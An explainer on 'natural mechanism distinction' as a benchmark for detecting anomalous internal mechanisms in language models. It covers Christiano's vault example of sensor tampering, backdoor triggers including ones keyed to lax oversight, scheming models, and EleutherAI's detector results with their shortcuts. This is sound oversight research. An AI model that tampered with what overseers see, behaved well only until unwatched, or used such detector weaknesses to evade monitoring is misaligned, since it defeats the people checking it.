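# Natural mechanism distinction as a benchmark for anomaly detection in pretrained language models

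## The 2022 proposal to tell apart two reasons for the same output

Natural mechanism distinction is a proposed test for tools that examine the inside of a neural network. A language model can produce the same output through different internal processes, which researchers call mechanisms. The test measures whether a detector that has been shown only one mechanism can tell when the model uses another. The mechanisms are "natural" because the model learned both in ordinary training, rather than having one planted for the detector to find.

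Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the task in his November 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The description takes up a few paragraphs of a long post. Most of the rest is about a larger worry, that an AI system could produce results that look good to the people checking them when the underlying facts are bad.

### A diamond that only looks safe

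ARC's usual illustration comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It uses a model called a predictor, which takes in the camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Among those that end with a diamond on the screen, some stop a thief, while others swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The judges see the same video in every case.

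Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat them all, and because they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. They start instead from the fact that the predictor forecast the video correctly. To forecast what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering. They call the problem of getting that information out of the model eliciting latent knowledge, the "ELK" in the title of the 2022 post.

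Christiano's 2022 proposal is to explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond in a set of cases where the diamond certainly stayed in place, then check whether that explanation still holds when the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case. In the original cases, the explanation is roughly that light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms, so one frame of video matches the next. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the frames still match because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation from stable atoms no longer applies. The approach does not require the model to answer questions about the vault, and it is attractive because nobody needs to have thought of this particular trick beforehand.

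### What makes an anomaly mechanistic

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the general form of this check. It flags outputs that a model produced for reasons unlike those behind its outputs on a set of reference inputs. Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels (2024), who list natural mechanism distinction among their open projects, divide a MAD task into three parts: a function to monitor, usually a neural network; a trusted set of inputs, on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal; and untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous, which the detector has to sort. The detector's designer may see untrusted inputs in advance but never their labels, because with labels the task would be ordinary supervised learning.

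The detector gives each untrusted input an anomaly score, which is higher for more suspicious inputs. A simple detector might record the model's activations (the numbers computed in its inner layers) on the trusted set, then score a new input by how far its activations are from their usual range.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual items. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, one of Christiano's co-authors on the vault report, compares it to a factory that measures its widgets and discards any whose measurements lie several standard deviations from the average. MAD instead looks for unusual reasoning behind an output. Xu gives the example of a model that learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. A detector should let this pass if the model adds by the old procedure, even though the input is new. Christiano points out that a model may also handle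 an innocuous input in an abnormal way.

He defines *f* as the model together with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, expressed as a number. On the trusted set, *f* varies around its average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the task is to work out how much of the deviation *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the same causes that make *f* vary on the trusted set, and how much comes from something new.

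The simple detector above does not really do this. An unusual input will often produce unusual activations even when the model handles it in the usual way, so distance from the normal range does not distinguish a new mechanism from, say, a new topic. A better definition of "mechanism" would help, but there is no agreed one, and Jenner and colleagues call finding it arguably the biggest part of the problem. One of Xu's cases in the interview shows why it is hard. Imagine a system that checks the date every day and behaves well as long as the date is before day 50. Training stops at day 40. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds and the detector should raise an alarm. But the same rule would also flag a harmless model the first time it processes a date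 in a new year, because the year never changed in training either.

Researchers have continued to work on MAD without a settled definition. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, still start from a trusted set. They test how far its samples can account for the model's output on a new input, and treat a failure to account for it as the sign of an anomaly.

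Researchers commonly evaluate anomaly scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Suppose three normal inputs receive scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two anomalous inputs receive 0.5 and 0.9. Matching each anomalous input with each normal one gives six pairs. The anomalous input scores higher in every pair except 0.5 with 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine the threshold for flagging an input. When anomalies are very rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

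### Backdoors, and why Christiano wanted something else as well

The first experimental problem in Christiano's post is backdoor attack detection. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that a trigger in the input sets off. In his version, a developer trains a model to do some task on a clean dataset and to output large numbers on a second, "backdoor" dataset, with little effect on its behaviour on clean inputs. The detector is given the clean data and has to recognise inputs on which the output is large because of the backdoor.

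Detecting backdoor attacks is a good test bed because two quite different mechanisms drive the model's behaviour, the experimenter knows which inputs use which, and even a tiny model can hold a backdoor. The problem can also be made very hard. Christiano suggests making the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor, and says that if the defender won reliably, it would meaningfully change his view of whether anyone can distinguish mechanisms inside a model. He separates the task from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition where entrants receive a model and must determine whether it has a backdoor, or reconstruct an input that triggers it. In attack detection, the detector is given the triggering input and only has to recognise it, which he expects to be radically easier.

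His reservation is that backdoors are artificial. A developer adds the second mechanism through separate training, so it may well leave a more obvious trace than the distinction he ultimately cares about, between a forecast that shows a diamond because one is in the room and a forecast that shows a diamond because someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor would produce the second kind of forecast simply because it is good at prediction, without anyone having trained it to do so as a special behaviour.

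### Five triples

Christiano's second problem therefore uses existing models without modifying them. Researchers choose a behaviour *X* that a model produces in more than one way, and collect a large trusted set of cases in which *X* is due to mechanism *A*. They then test whether a detector can separate new cases of *X* due to *A* from new cases due to a mechanism *B* that was absent from the trusted set. Christiano gives five examples of *X*, *A* and *B* for a language model. He does not say what a detector would have to pick up in each, but the set-ups suggest an answer.

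In one example, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. In the trusted cases, the model itself lacks the answer. In the new cases, the model has the answer but writes the character as ignorant or as a liar. Suppose a schoolboy in a story says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the model never learned the right answer, its inner layers should contain no trace of Canberra. If it has learned the answer but is portraying an ignorant boy, Canberra may well be there, along with something about the boy that keeps it out of the text. The detector would have to identify a correct answer that the model computed but did not use. EleutherAI, a research group, later deliberately trained a related contrast into models it called quirky models.

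Another triple concerns a person who hears the same question twice in different words and gives consistent answers. Normally the model recognises that the two questions are the same. In the anomalous cases, it answers each separately and the answers happen to agree. These cases lack the usual link from the first question to the second answer, but they need not involve any new activity in the model, so a detector that looks only for unfamiliar activity could miss them. A detector would have a better chance if it altered the model's record of the first answer and checked whether the second changed.

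In the third example, a character screams because the model has written the character as either scared (the trusted cases) or excited. The detector has to tell which emotion led to the scream. This seems easy for a murder scene or a lottery win, but harder for a passenger on a roller coaster, where the model could plausibly draw on both emotions at once.

In the fourth and most abstract triple, the model outputs "yes" when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true. In the trusted set it does so because it evaluates the first as true, and later because it evaluates the second as true. A detector would have to trace the "yes" back to the right proposition. Christiano regards these as different mechanisms. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, where he posted the text as paulfchristiano (2022), he takes a circuit that outputs 1 whenever either of two sub-circuits does and describes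 these as intuitively two totally different mechanisms. One could instead argue that the model does the same thing each time, judging two claims and combining the verdicts, and that only the content differs. A detector that treats both cases as one mechanism would be scored as failing on Christiano's reading, but is arguably right on the other.

The last example uses clock times. After giving 12:03pm as the time of one event, the model gives 12:04pm for a second. Usually this is because it places the two events a minute apart, as with a starting gun and the end of a short race. In the new cases, it treats the second event as scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the first, like the next day's edition of a midday broadcast. The output is the same because a clock time omits the day, so the detector would have to find the interval the model used before writing the time.

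None of the *B* mechanisms is bad, so separating excitement from fear shows that a detector can register a change of mechanism, but not that it can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The vault example has the same problem. Christiano warns in an appendix that if the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, a detector may flag a clever new defence of the diamond as strongly as a doctored camera.

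### What the task was meant to achieve

Christiano thought researchers could use such triples to improve their detection methods and to learn from successes and failures when anomaly detection is possible at all. He thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts, would probably benefit most. In his view, the field needs "downstream" tasks that show whether it is making progress, and performance at telling *A* from *B* can be scored. If interpretability tools could do this, he would think it more likely that they could also help with the vault problem, or with a model that behaves well only until it has an opportunity not to. He also preferred working on problems of this kind to working on ELK directly, because existing models already provide hard anomaly detection problems but not hard instances of ELK.

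Christiano's follow-up for the Alignment Research Center, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, considers in theory when detection is possible. Its hardest example is Fermat's test for whether a number *n* is prime. The test picks a random smaller number *a*, divides *aⁿ* by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes whatever the choice of *a*, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because the numbers one less than its prime factors (2, 10 and 16) all happen to divide 560. The test therefore gives the same output through two different mechanisms, primality for the primes and a run of coincidences for 561.

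Better tests do separate the two kinds of number, and Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient procedure could tell apart. He did not find this very reassuring, because people had Fermat's test long before they had the better ones, and a training process might likewise produce a mechanism that nobody knows how to recognise. His rough guess was a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A failure on a natural triple could therefore mean that the detector is weak or that no efficient detector could find the difference, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. For screams and clock times, a weak detector seems much more likely.

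### Whether the approach could fail a test

Ramana Kumar objected in a comment on the forum post that the approach was unfalsifiable. He argued that a counterexample would need a predictor that correctly predicts that the diamond will look safe, "knows" that it is not safe, but makes its prediction for the usual reason. If "knowing" this simply means that the usual explanation no longer applies, the last two conditions contradict each other and no counterexample can exist. ARC would then have solved the problem by choosing a convenient definition of "know". Kumar added that he was not very confident of this.

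Christiano replied that the plan could fail in several ordinary ways. ARC might never find a workable notion of explanation, a way to check whether an explanation applies to a given input, or an efficient method of finding explanations. He granted that the plan also rests on a fuzzier philosophical claim that if every small explanation of the model's behaviour in training also covers the present input, then the model does not know that anything odd is going on. He argued that people could challenge this claim too, by looking for a case in which a model intuitively does know the difference between two mechanisms but no explanation separates them. If ARC did solve the concrete problems, researchers could test whether the method detects backdoors, sensor tampering or natural mechanism distinctions.

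He said that a success would not imply that the method can recognise sensor tampering in the real world. But he thought it would be much stronger empirical evidence than most approaches to AI alignment can provide, since he saw no reason for such a method to break down around human level in particular. He also conceded that these checks are hard to do without a clear formal account of explanation. He restated Kumar's complaint as the difficulty of judging the third step of a plan before the first is complete.

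The reply seems right about natural mechanism distinctions, provided that someone has established which mechanism was at work without relying on the detector or on the definition of explanation behind it. A detector can then be plainly wrong about whether a character screamed from fear, and Kumar's circle does not arise. An experimenter who uses a backdoor has that knowledge from having built it, but for a pretrained model it has to come from somewhere else.

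## The 2024 project list and what such a benchmark would need

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels included Christiano's task in their 2024 list of open projects, *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. In a two-sentence entry, they write that natural mechanism distinction has the same structure as backdoor detection, except that the anomalous behaviour is already present in the pretrained model, which "might make it a better proxy for realistic problems". A proxy task has known answers and stands in for a problem whose answers nobody knows, such as whether an AI system has doctored a camera feed. The entry gives no examples and does not explain how an experimenter would find out which mechanism the model used.

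Elsewhere in the post, Jenner and colleagues say they hope that benchmarks, as a standard collection of example problems, can partly make up for the lack of an agreed definition of a mechanism. They also expect benchmarks to show whether interpretability tools are useful. One example is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. It is hard to judge how much an autoencoder helps people understand a network, but much easier to run a simple anomaly detector with and without one and compare the scores. They acknowledge that this comparison does not measure understanding, and they think simple baselines are likely to be much stronger than current interpretability techniques.

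### How good a proxy it would be

Another entry in the list, on scheming, gives a reason to doubt that natural distinctions resemble the cases people worry about most. A scheming model behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue its own goals. It would misbehave for the first time when that chance came, whereas a backdoored model has already misbehaved in training, because its developer trained it on the trigger. Jenner and colleagues group natural mechanism distinction with backdoors because in both cases training explicitly teaches the model the bad behaviour.

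"Explicitly" seems too strong for a natural distinction. Nobody singles out ignorant characters as something a language model should learn to write, and Christiano's examples involve no bad behaviour. But pretraining text contains plenty of ignorant characters, so the model is still trained to write them, and the contrast with scheming holds.

Training the model further on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it makes little sense against a scheming model, because the model already behaves well on such data. A detection method could therefore do well on backdoors and be useless against scheming. Jenner and colleagues suggest that two other tasks might be better proxies for scheming. One is detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to mislead a network. The other is detecting when a misleading correlation that held throughout training breaks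 down.

They also raise a more general objection to their own programme. Researchers can only score a detector on cases where they know the answer, and all such cases might be poor proxies for realistic ones, with no easy way to tell. Realistic cases might also come with information that a standard benchmark leaves out, such as records of failed tampering attempts or a few known anomalies. A more specialised method would then be the better choice.

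Their reply to the worry about proxies is to build many benchmarks, each isolating one of the difficulties they expect, and to look for methods that do well on all of them. Researchers can also make benchmarks harder, for instance by training a model to evade a detector or by searching for inputs the detector misses. A natural benchmark allows only the search for inputs, because it requires an unmodified model. Building many benchmarks is a reasonable way to handle flaws that vary from one to another, but it helps less with a flaw they all share. All of them consist of cases simple enough for the experimenter to know what happened.

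### Existing benchmarks and the *cupbearer* library

Jenner and colleagues name three existing sources of benchmarks: backdoor detection, in which they include "sleeper agents" (models trained to switch behaviour when a trigger appears) and EleutherAI's quirky models; the detection of adversarial examples; and a measurement tampering benchmark from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had no concrete plans to continue that work. Jenner and colleagues wanted harder tampering tasks with strong reasons to believe that a solution exists, so that failure would count against the whole approach. Adversarial examples come closest to a natural distinction because they don't require modifying the network. But they are still specially constructed inputs, unlike a story about an ignorant schoolboy.

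Jenner's *cupbearer* is a Python library meant to make such benchmarks easy to combine. Its common interface for tasks and detectors lets users run a new detector on all the existing tasks, or try all the existing detectors on a new task. It comes with scripts for training and evaluating detectors and with several ready-made tasks and detectors, "currently not that many" according to its README. The README does not list the tasks, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them is a natural distinction.

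The worked example in an early release of *cupbearer* shows how to detect a backdoor. The user trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits, but to classify any image with a white pixel in the top left corner as a zero. A detector then scores each new image by how far the network's activations lie from their usual range on clean images. The user tests the detector on a mixture of clean images and images with the white pixel. As a control, the instructions also suggest testing it on images with random noise, which the network never learned to treat as a trigger. If the detector flags these, it is reacting to odd-looking images and not to the backdoor.

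Rehnberg received computing time for the project at Chalmers University of Technology from October 2023 to November 2024, according to *Machine Learning Safety* (2023), a record from NAISS, Sweden's national supercomputing organisation. EleutherAI built the code for its experiments on a copy of the library, which its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* links to. Development of the original seems to have slowed after that. As of August 2025, the *cupbearer* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code, gave January 2025 as the date of the last change.

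### One test item, worked through

Christiano describes each of his five triples in a few words, and the 2024 post adds none. The following sketch, which is not from either post, uses invented stories and numbers to show how one triple could become a test item. In this triple, a story character answers wrongly, either because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because the character does.

Each story features Ana, who has taught geography for twenty years, and Ben, who has never opened an atlas. A visitor asks one of them for the capital of a country, and the model completes the reply. Suppose the model has learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra but not that the capital of Palau is Ngerulmud, and gives the former capital, Koror, instead. If the visitor asks Ana about Palau, she says Koror because the model has not learned the correct answer. If the visitor asks Ben about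 Australia, he may say Sydney because the model is portraying someone who knows little geography. Each person can be asked about a capital the model has learned or one it has not, which gives four combinations.

| | The visitor asks Ana, who should know | The visitor asks Ben, who should not |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the answer | Right answer, so not a test case | Wrong answer because of the character: anomalous |
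| The model lacks the answer | Wrong answer because the model lacks it: trusted | Wrong answer, and both reasons may apply |

The detector receives a large set of trusted stories. It then has to separate new stories of the same kind from anomalous ones in a mixture where every story ends in a wrong answer.

The experimenter needs a label for each story, and the wrong answer does not provide one. Keenan and colleagues start from the problem that people can often check whether an output is correct but cannot reliably tell whether a normal mechanism produced it. In other kinds of experiment, the output can be informative. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) introduces a collection of tasks in which a language model has to find a piece of information in a text, such as the city where a story takes place. Different requests about the same text must have different answers, so the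 model's next word shows which request it carried out. In a natural mechanism distinction, the output cannot serve this purpose because, by definition, both mechanisms must produce the same one.

The obvious way to get a label is to ask the model the question directly, with no story around it. A pretrained model that hasn't been tuned for conversation continues text, so the question could go at the end of a quiz sheet with the earlier answers filled in. A model may succeed with one wording and fail with another, so the experimenter might try ten, count the model as having the answer if it is right at least nine times and as lacking it if it is never right, and drop every question in between. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so it would be sensible to check that the results do not depend on them.

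A direct question shows that the model can produce "Canberra", but not that Ben's ignorance is why the word is missing from the story. Something else in the story might have kept the model from retrieving the answer, in which case Ben would be wrong for much the same reason as Ana is about Palau. To rule this out, the experimenter can put the same question to Ana and leave everything else in the story unchanged. If the probability of "Canberra" rises from 5% to 90%, the choice of character made the difference. If Ana says Sydney too, the story is not a clean example and the experimenter should discard it. In a trusted story, Ana is already the expert, so the experimenter needs to check that nothing about her accounts for the mistake.

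This procedure shows what the answer depends on, but not exactly how the model produced it. The model might retrieve "Canberra" and then suppress it, or it might represent early that Ben doesn't know the capital and never retrieve it. Both cases would receive the anomalous label. A detector that looks for unused correct answers would catch only the first, so a low score could mean that the model mostly uses the second mechanism.

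### When both reasons hold

If the visitor asks Ben about Palau, the model lacks the answer and the story also calls for a mistake. The direct question doesn't show which of these caused a wrong answer. Replacing Ben with Ana helps a little. If she says Koror and he says Honolulu, his ignorance evidently affected the answer. If both say Koror, his ignorance may have had no effect, or the model may have produced the same word in a different way.

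The simplest policy is to leave these stories out of the main score. They should also stay out of the trusted set, because including them would train a detector to treat ignorant characters as normal. Their scores would still be worth reporting separately. Christiano's formulation is about how much of an output comes from the usual causes, which allows for degrees, and one might expect a good detector to place many of these stories between the clear cases.

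### How wording could give the label away

Every story needs both Ana and Ben. If each story had only one character, an expert in all the trusted stories and a dunce in all the anomalous ones, a detector could separate the two sets perfectly by reacting to phrases such as "never opened an atlas", and its score would not measure whether it can distinguish mechanisms. The characters' names and the order in which the story introduces them should also vary at random.

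The difference in countries is harder to fix. A model either has or lacks the answer to a question, so the trusted and anomalous stories can never share questions. The trusted set will tend to contain places like Palau and the anomalous set places like Australia. A detector that gave higher scores to better-known countries could reach an AUROC of 1. The wrong answers may also differ in how common they are, since "Sydney" is a much more common word than "Koror".

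Several controls would expose shortcuts of this kind. One is a story in which Ben has never learned to read music, a kind of ignorance that does not affect what he knows about capital cities. If the visitor asks him about Palau, his mistake comes from the gap in the model's knowledge, and the detector should score the story like a trusted one. A high score would suggest that the detector reacts to any mention of ignorance. The experimenter can check that the musical detail is irrelevant by asking this Ben about Australia and confirming that he says Canberra.

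A benchmark could control for fame by adding obscure questions about well-known countries to the trusted set, such as a question about a minor Australian official whose name the model has not learned. The anomalous set could include questions about little-known countries whose capitals the model has learned. If the AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.6 once the two sets are matched for fame, most of the original score probably came from the choice of countries.

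It also makes sense to test for leaks by training a simple classifier on only the words of the stories, with the correct labels. This test is deliberately strict, since the detector itself never receives labels. No design could defeat every possible classifier, because for a given model the text determines which mechanism it will use. But if word counts are enough to separate the two sets, a good score for the detector is weak evidence that it has picked up anything more.

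A further check is to run the same story on a second language model that, unlike the first, has not learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Suppose both models have Ben say Sydney, so the story and answer are worded identically. If the detector, fitted separately to each model, ranks the story as far more anomalous in the first model, the wording alone cannot explain the difference. The two models will differ in other ways too, so a single story would prove little, but a consistent pattern over hundreds of stories would be hard to explain by wording.

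### Why a backdoor is easier to label

With a backdoor, the experimenter can skip most of this work. In the digit example, the label depends on whether one pixel is white. The experimenter chose that pixel, trained the network to respond to it, and can confirm that the training worked by making the pixel white in a few images and checking that the answers change to zero. They don't have to ask what the network had learned beforehand or argue about the wording of a prompt.

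Some difficulties remain even with the trigger. The model would classify a handwritten zero with a white corner as a zero even without the corner, so the digit's shape and the corner are both reasons for the answer, as when Ben is asked about Palau. The trigger also makes anomalous inputs visibly different from normal ones, so the experiment needs the control with random noise, which plays the same role as the Ben who cannot read music.

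Some backdoors are closer to the natural case. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post on reconstructing triggers, distinguishes triggers that are fixed strings from triggers that are concepts, such as the model detecting that it is under little oversight. The post argues that concept triggers are more relevant to alignment because they better represent undesirable mechanisms that arise naturally. Concept triggers also make labels less certain, because a prompt that describes lax oversight activates the backdoor only if the model recognises that oversight is lax, whereas anyone can check whether a prompt ends in a particular string.

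Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center proposes toy versions of the vault problem, which offer another way to obtain labels. A network learns to predict two sensors in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In the trusted cases, a single moving pattern called a glider passes one sensor and reaches the other exactly 200 steps later. In the anomalous cases, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing by chance. The experimenter can label each case with certainty by replaying the grid and counting the gliders, which isn't possible for a language model's stories because they have no underlying grid. The label describes only what happened in the grid, and doesn't establish whether the network represents one glider or two.

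### Adversarial prompts that give the right answer

A reader commenting on the 2024 post proposed another source of test cases. Earlier work had shown that an automated search can find odd-looking text that makes a language model produce almost any chosen output. The reader suggested pairing an ordinary request for the sum of 78 and 92 with a version containing text designed to make the model answer 170 regardless of the sum. The model would give the same answer both times, once by adding and once because of the inserted text. This method requires no change to the model, and the pairs need not be limited to arithmetic.

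Jenner agreed that such prompts should be detectable as mechanistic anomalies, since the answer no longer varies with the question, which intuitively makes the reason for it different. But he said that when the inserted text leads to the correct answer, it may be hard to know how much the anomalous mechanism is present, if at all, because the model could still be adding. Changing the numbers to 31 and 45 would show whether the text can make the model answer 170, but not how much the text contributed when addition also gives 170. He added that nobody really understands how these prompts work, which makes any result harder to interpret. Cases with a wrong answer are more clearly unusual, but he thought they might also be much easier to detect.

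## EleutherAI's tests on fine-tuned models, 2023 to 2025

EleutherAI ran the closest large follow-up to Christiano's task, but it used mechanisms created by fine-tuning rather than natural ones. Its researchers trained language models further on a narrow set of examples until each model had two ways of answering the same kind of question. They then tested whether a detector given examples of only one way could recognise the other. As with a backdoor, the researchers know which prompts should trigger the second mechanism. But a typical backdoor produces one fixed response, while these models compute an answer to the question with either mechanism, and the two answers are often the same.

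### Alice, Bob and the first result

Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI described the first of these "quirky" models in December 2023, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. The model answers as accurately as it can when a prompt names Alice, but follows a faulty rule when the prompt names Bob. A typical question asks whether Bob thinks a certain city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The twelve datasets cover capital cities, the populations and hemispheres of cities, authors, science questions (SciQ), whether a text expresses positive or negative sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI), and five kinds of arithmetic.

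Bob is sometimes right. Suppose, for illustration, that he checks only the last digit of a sum. He would accept 17 + 25 = 52, which Alice would reject, but both would accept 17 + 25 = 42. On the correct sum, the model would give the same output for Alice as for Bob, but for different reasons, as in Christiano's triples.

Mallen and colleagues mainly tested whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could recover the right answer when the model gives Bob's wrong one. The probes did so even on harder questions than those in their training data, and probes on the middle layers worked best. A quirky model's activations can therefore contain a correct answer that the model does not give, as in the Canberra example.

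For their anomaly detector, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's output on Alice's easy questions, then computed an anomaly score from the probes' predictions. EleutherAI later reported an average AUROC of 0.95 across all the datasets, and close to 0.99 on those where the models had become strongly quirky.

These scores had a serious flaw because every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained Bob. A detector fitted to Alice's prompts could score perfectly by flagging any prompt without her name. This is a simpler form of the wording problem in the Ana and Ben stories.

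### Sixteen names of each kind

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. They fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on both groups. The detector's trusted data contain only the first four Alice-like names, and the test data contain the last twelve names from each group. Every test name is therefore new to the detector, so it can't distinguish the two groups by flagging unfamiliar names.

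The questions also differ in difficulty, with trusted questions drawn from the easiest quarter of each dataset and test questions from the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's work on easy problems but need the detector for hard ones. The detector must not flag Alice's hard questions, even though they differ from anything in the trusted set. Midway through Mistral's layers, EleutherAI found that the population prompts differed along two main directions, one separating Alice's prompts from Bob's and the other largely separating easy questions from hard ones.

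The extra names made detection harder. With them, a simple detector on Mistral scored no better on any task except modular addition, and often much worse. EleutherAI had expected the original probe method to be fairly unaffected, since a good probe should ignore the name, but it also did significantly worse. The names therefore probably accounted for some of the original score of 0.95.

The repair leaves at least one shortcut. The model still has to sort the names into two groups to determine which way to answer, and a detector may pick up the result of that sorting instead of the faulty rule that follows from it.

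### How the detectors compute a score

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. An online detector is given only trusted data before it scores a new prompt, as would be necessary to catch a model's first misbehaviour. An offline detector also gets the unlabelled test prompts as a batch, which suits a developer who collects suspicious cases and improves the detector over time. These definitions follow the paper; a later EleutherAI post describes the offline setting differently, with easy Bob prompts in the training data.

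The basic online detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. If *x* is the list of activations at some layer for a new prompt, *μ* their average on the trusted set, and Σ their covariance matrix (which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together), the distance *D* is given by

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

For a single activation, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several, it also accounts for which activations normally rise and fall together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that raises both to 1 has a distance of about 1. A prompt that raises one to 1 and lowers the other to −1 has a distance of about 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

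Quantum entropy, an offline score, rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to distance along directions in which the test data vary much more. Bob's prompts will create such a direction if they all depart from the trusted data in a similar way. The score suits the quirky models because Bob uses one rule throughout a dataset and his prompts make up a substantial part of the test data. EleutherAI pointed out that this advantage might disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples of them, since each anomaly could then be new.

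Neither method looks at what the activations do. Attribution patching, a technique from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, estimates how much the model's output would change if one of its parts behaved differently. In these experiments, the output *y* is the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". The parts are attention heads, which carry information between words. If *a* is a head's activation on the current prompt and *a*′ its average, then replacing one with the other changes *y* by approximately

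(*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*y*/∂*a*.

The gradient on the right measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the head. A single calculation gives it for all heads, so the model doesn't have to be run again for each replacement. The detector then looks for unusual patterns in these estimated effects. Johnston and colleagues reasoned that where Alice and Bob disagree, some internal change may switch the output from Bob's answer to Alice's, and the heads involved should have different effects from usual.

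In principle, the new methods come closer to detecting a mechanism than measuring distances between activations does, but EleutherAI reported in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that none of them consistently beat baselines that used activations alone.

### Strong on arithmetic, weak elsewhere on Llama

Quantum entropy on activations did best, with a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Online detectors did somewhat worse. On Mistral, the best one combined probes with attribution patching and reached 0.852. Mahalanobis distance on activations reached 0.816, although EleutherAI's earlier post reported 0.871 for it and ranked it first among the online methods. The table uses the per-task results from Johnston and colleagues.

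| Task | Mistral, mean over detectors | Llama, mean over detectors | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | not given | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
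| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| NLI | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

On Llama, the mean score across detectors ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic tasks and from 0.42 to 0.53 on the others. Quantum entropy likewise did better on arithmetic. It separated the two characters perfectly on all five arithmetic tasks and averaged about 0.58 on the rest, for an overall average of 0.791.

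Johnston and colleagues also scored detection separately on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. Quantum entropy scored 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama, compared with 0.964 and 0.766 on questions where the answers differ. The same-answer results are the closest to natural mechanism distinction, because the detector cannot succeed on those questions by spotting a wrong answer. It could still succeed by detecting how the model classified the name.

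Most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks. One detector used a sparse autoencoder and counted features that were never active on trusted data. Across tasks and layers on Llama, its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, and their averages were almost identical, at 0.737 and 0.741. Jenner and colleagues had hoped benchmarks would make this comparison possible, and here the autoencoder gave no advantage. But the EleutherAI team had trained it on the original Llama, before fine-tuning, so it may have lacked features for whatever the fine-tuning added.

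Results from attribution patching differed more from those based on activations. For NLI on Mistral, a detector that compares each prompt with its nearest trusted neighbours scored 0.51 on activations but 0.96 on attribution effects. But simply combining the two did not raise the average, and on Llama the attribution detectors were mostly worse.

### Models that never became quirky

Fine-tuning failed on some datasets, where the models began to overfit before learning to answer differently for the two groups of names. Johnston and colleagues list the failed datasets as modular addition and authors for Mistral, and SciQ, hemisphere and authors for Llama. In their discussion of the results, the Llama failures are instead NLI, SciQ and hemisphere. EleutherAI's first post had listed authors and capitals. The paper's stated policy was to exclude failed cases, because a detector can't be expected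 to find an anomaly that isn't there, but several remain in its results.

This makes Llama's average misleadingly low. Leaving out NLI, SciQ and hemisphere raises its mean for quantum entropy from 0.79 to about 0.90. The remaining scores are perfect on arithmetic and disappointing on population and sentiment.

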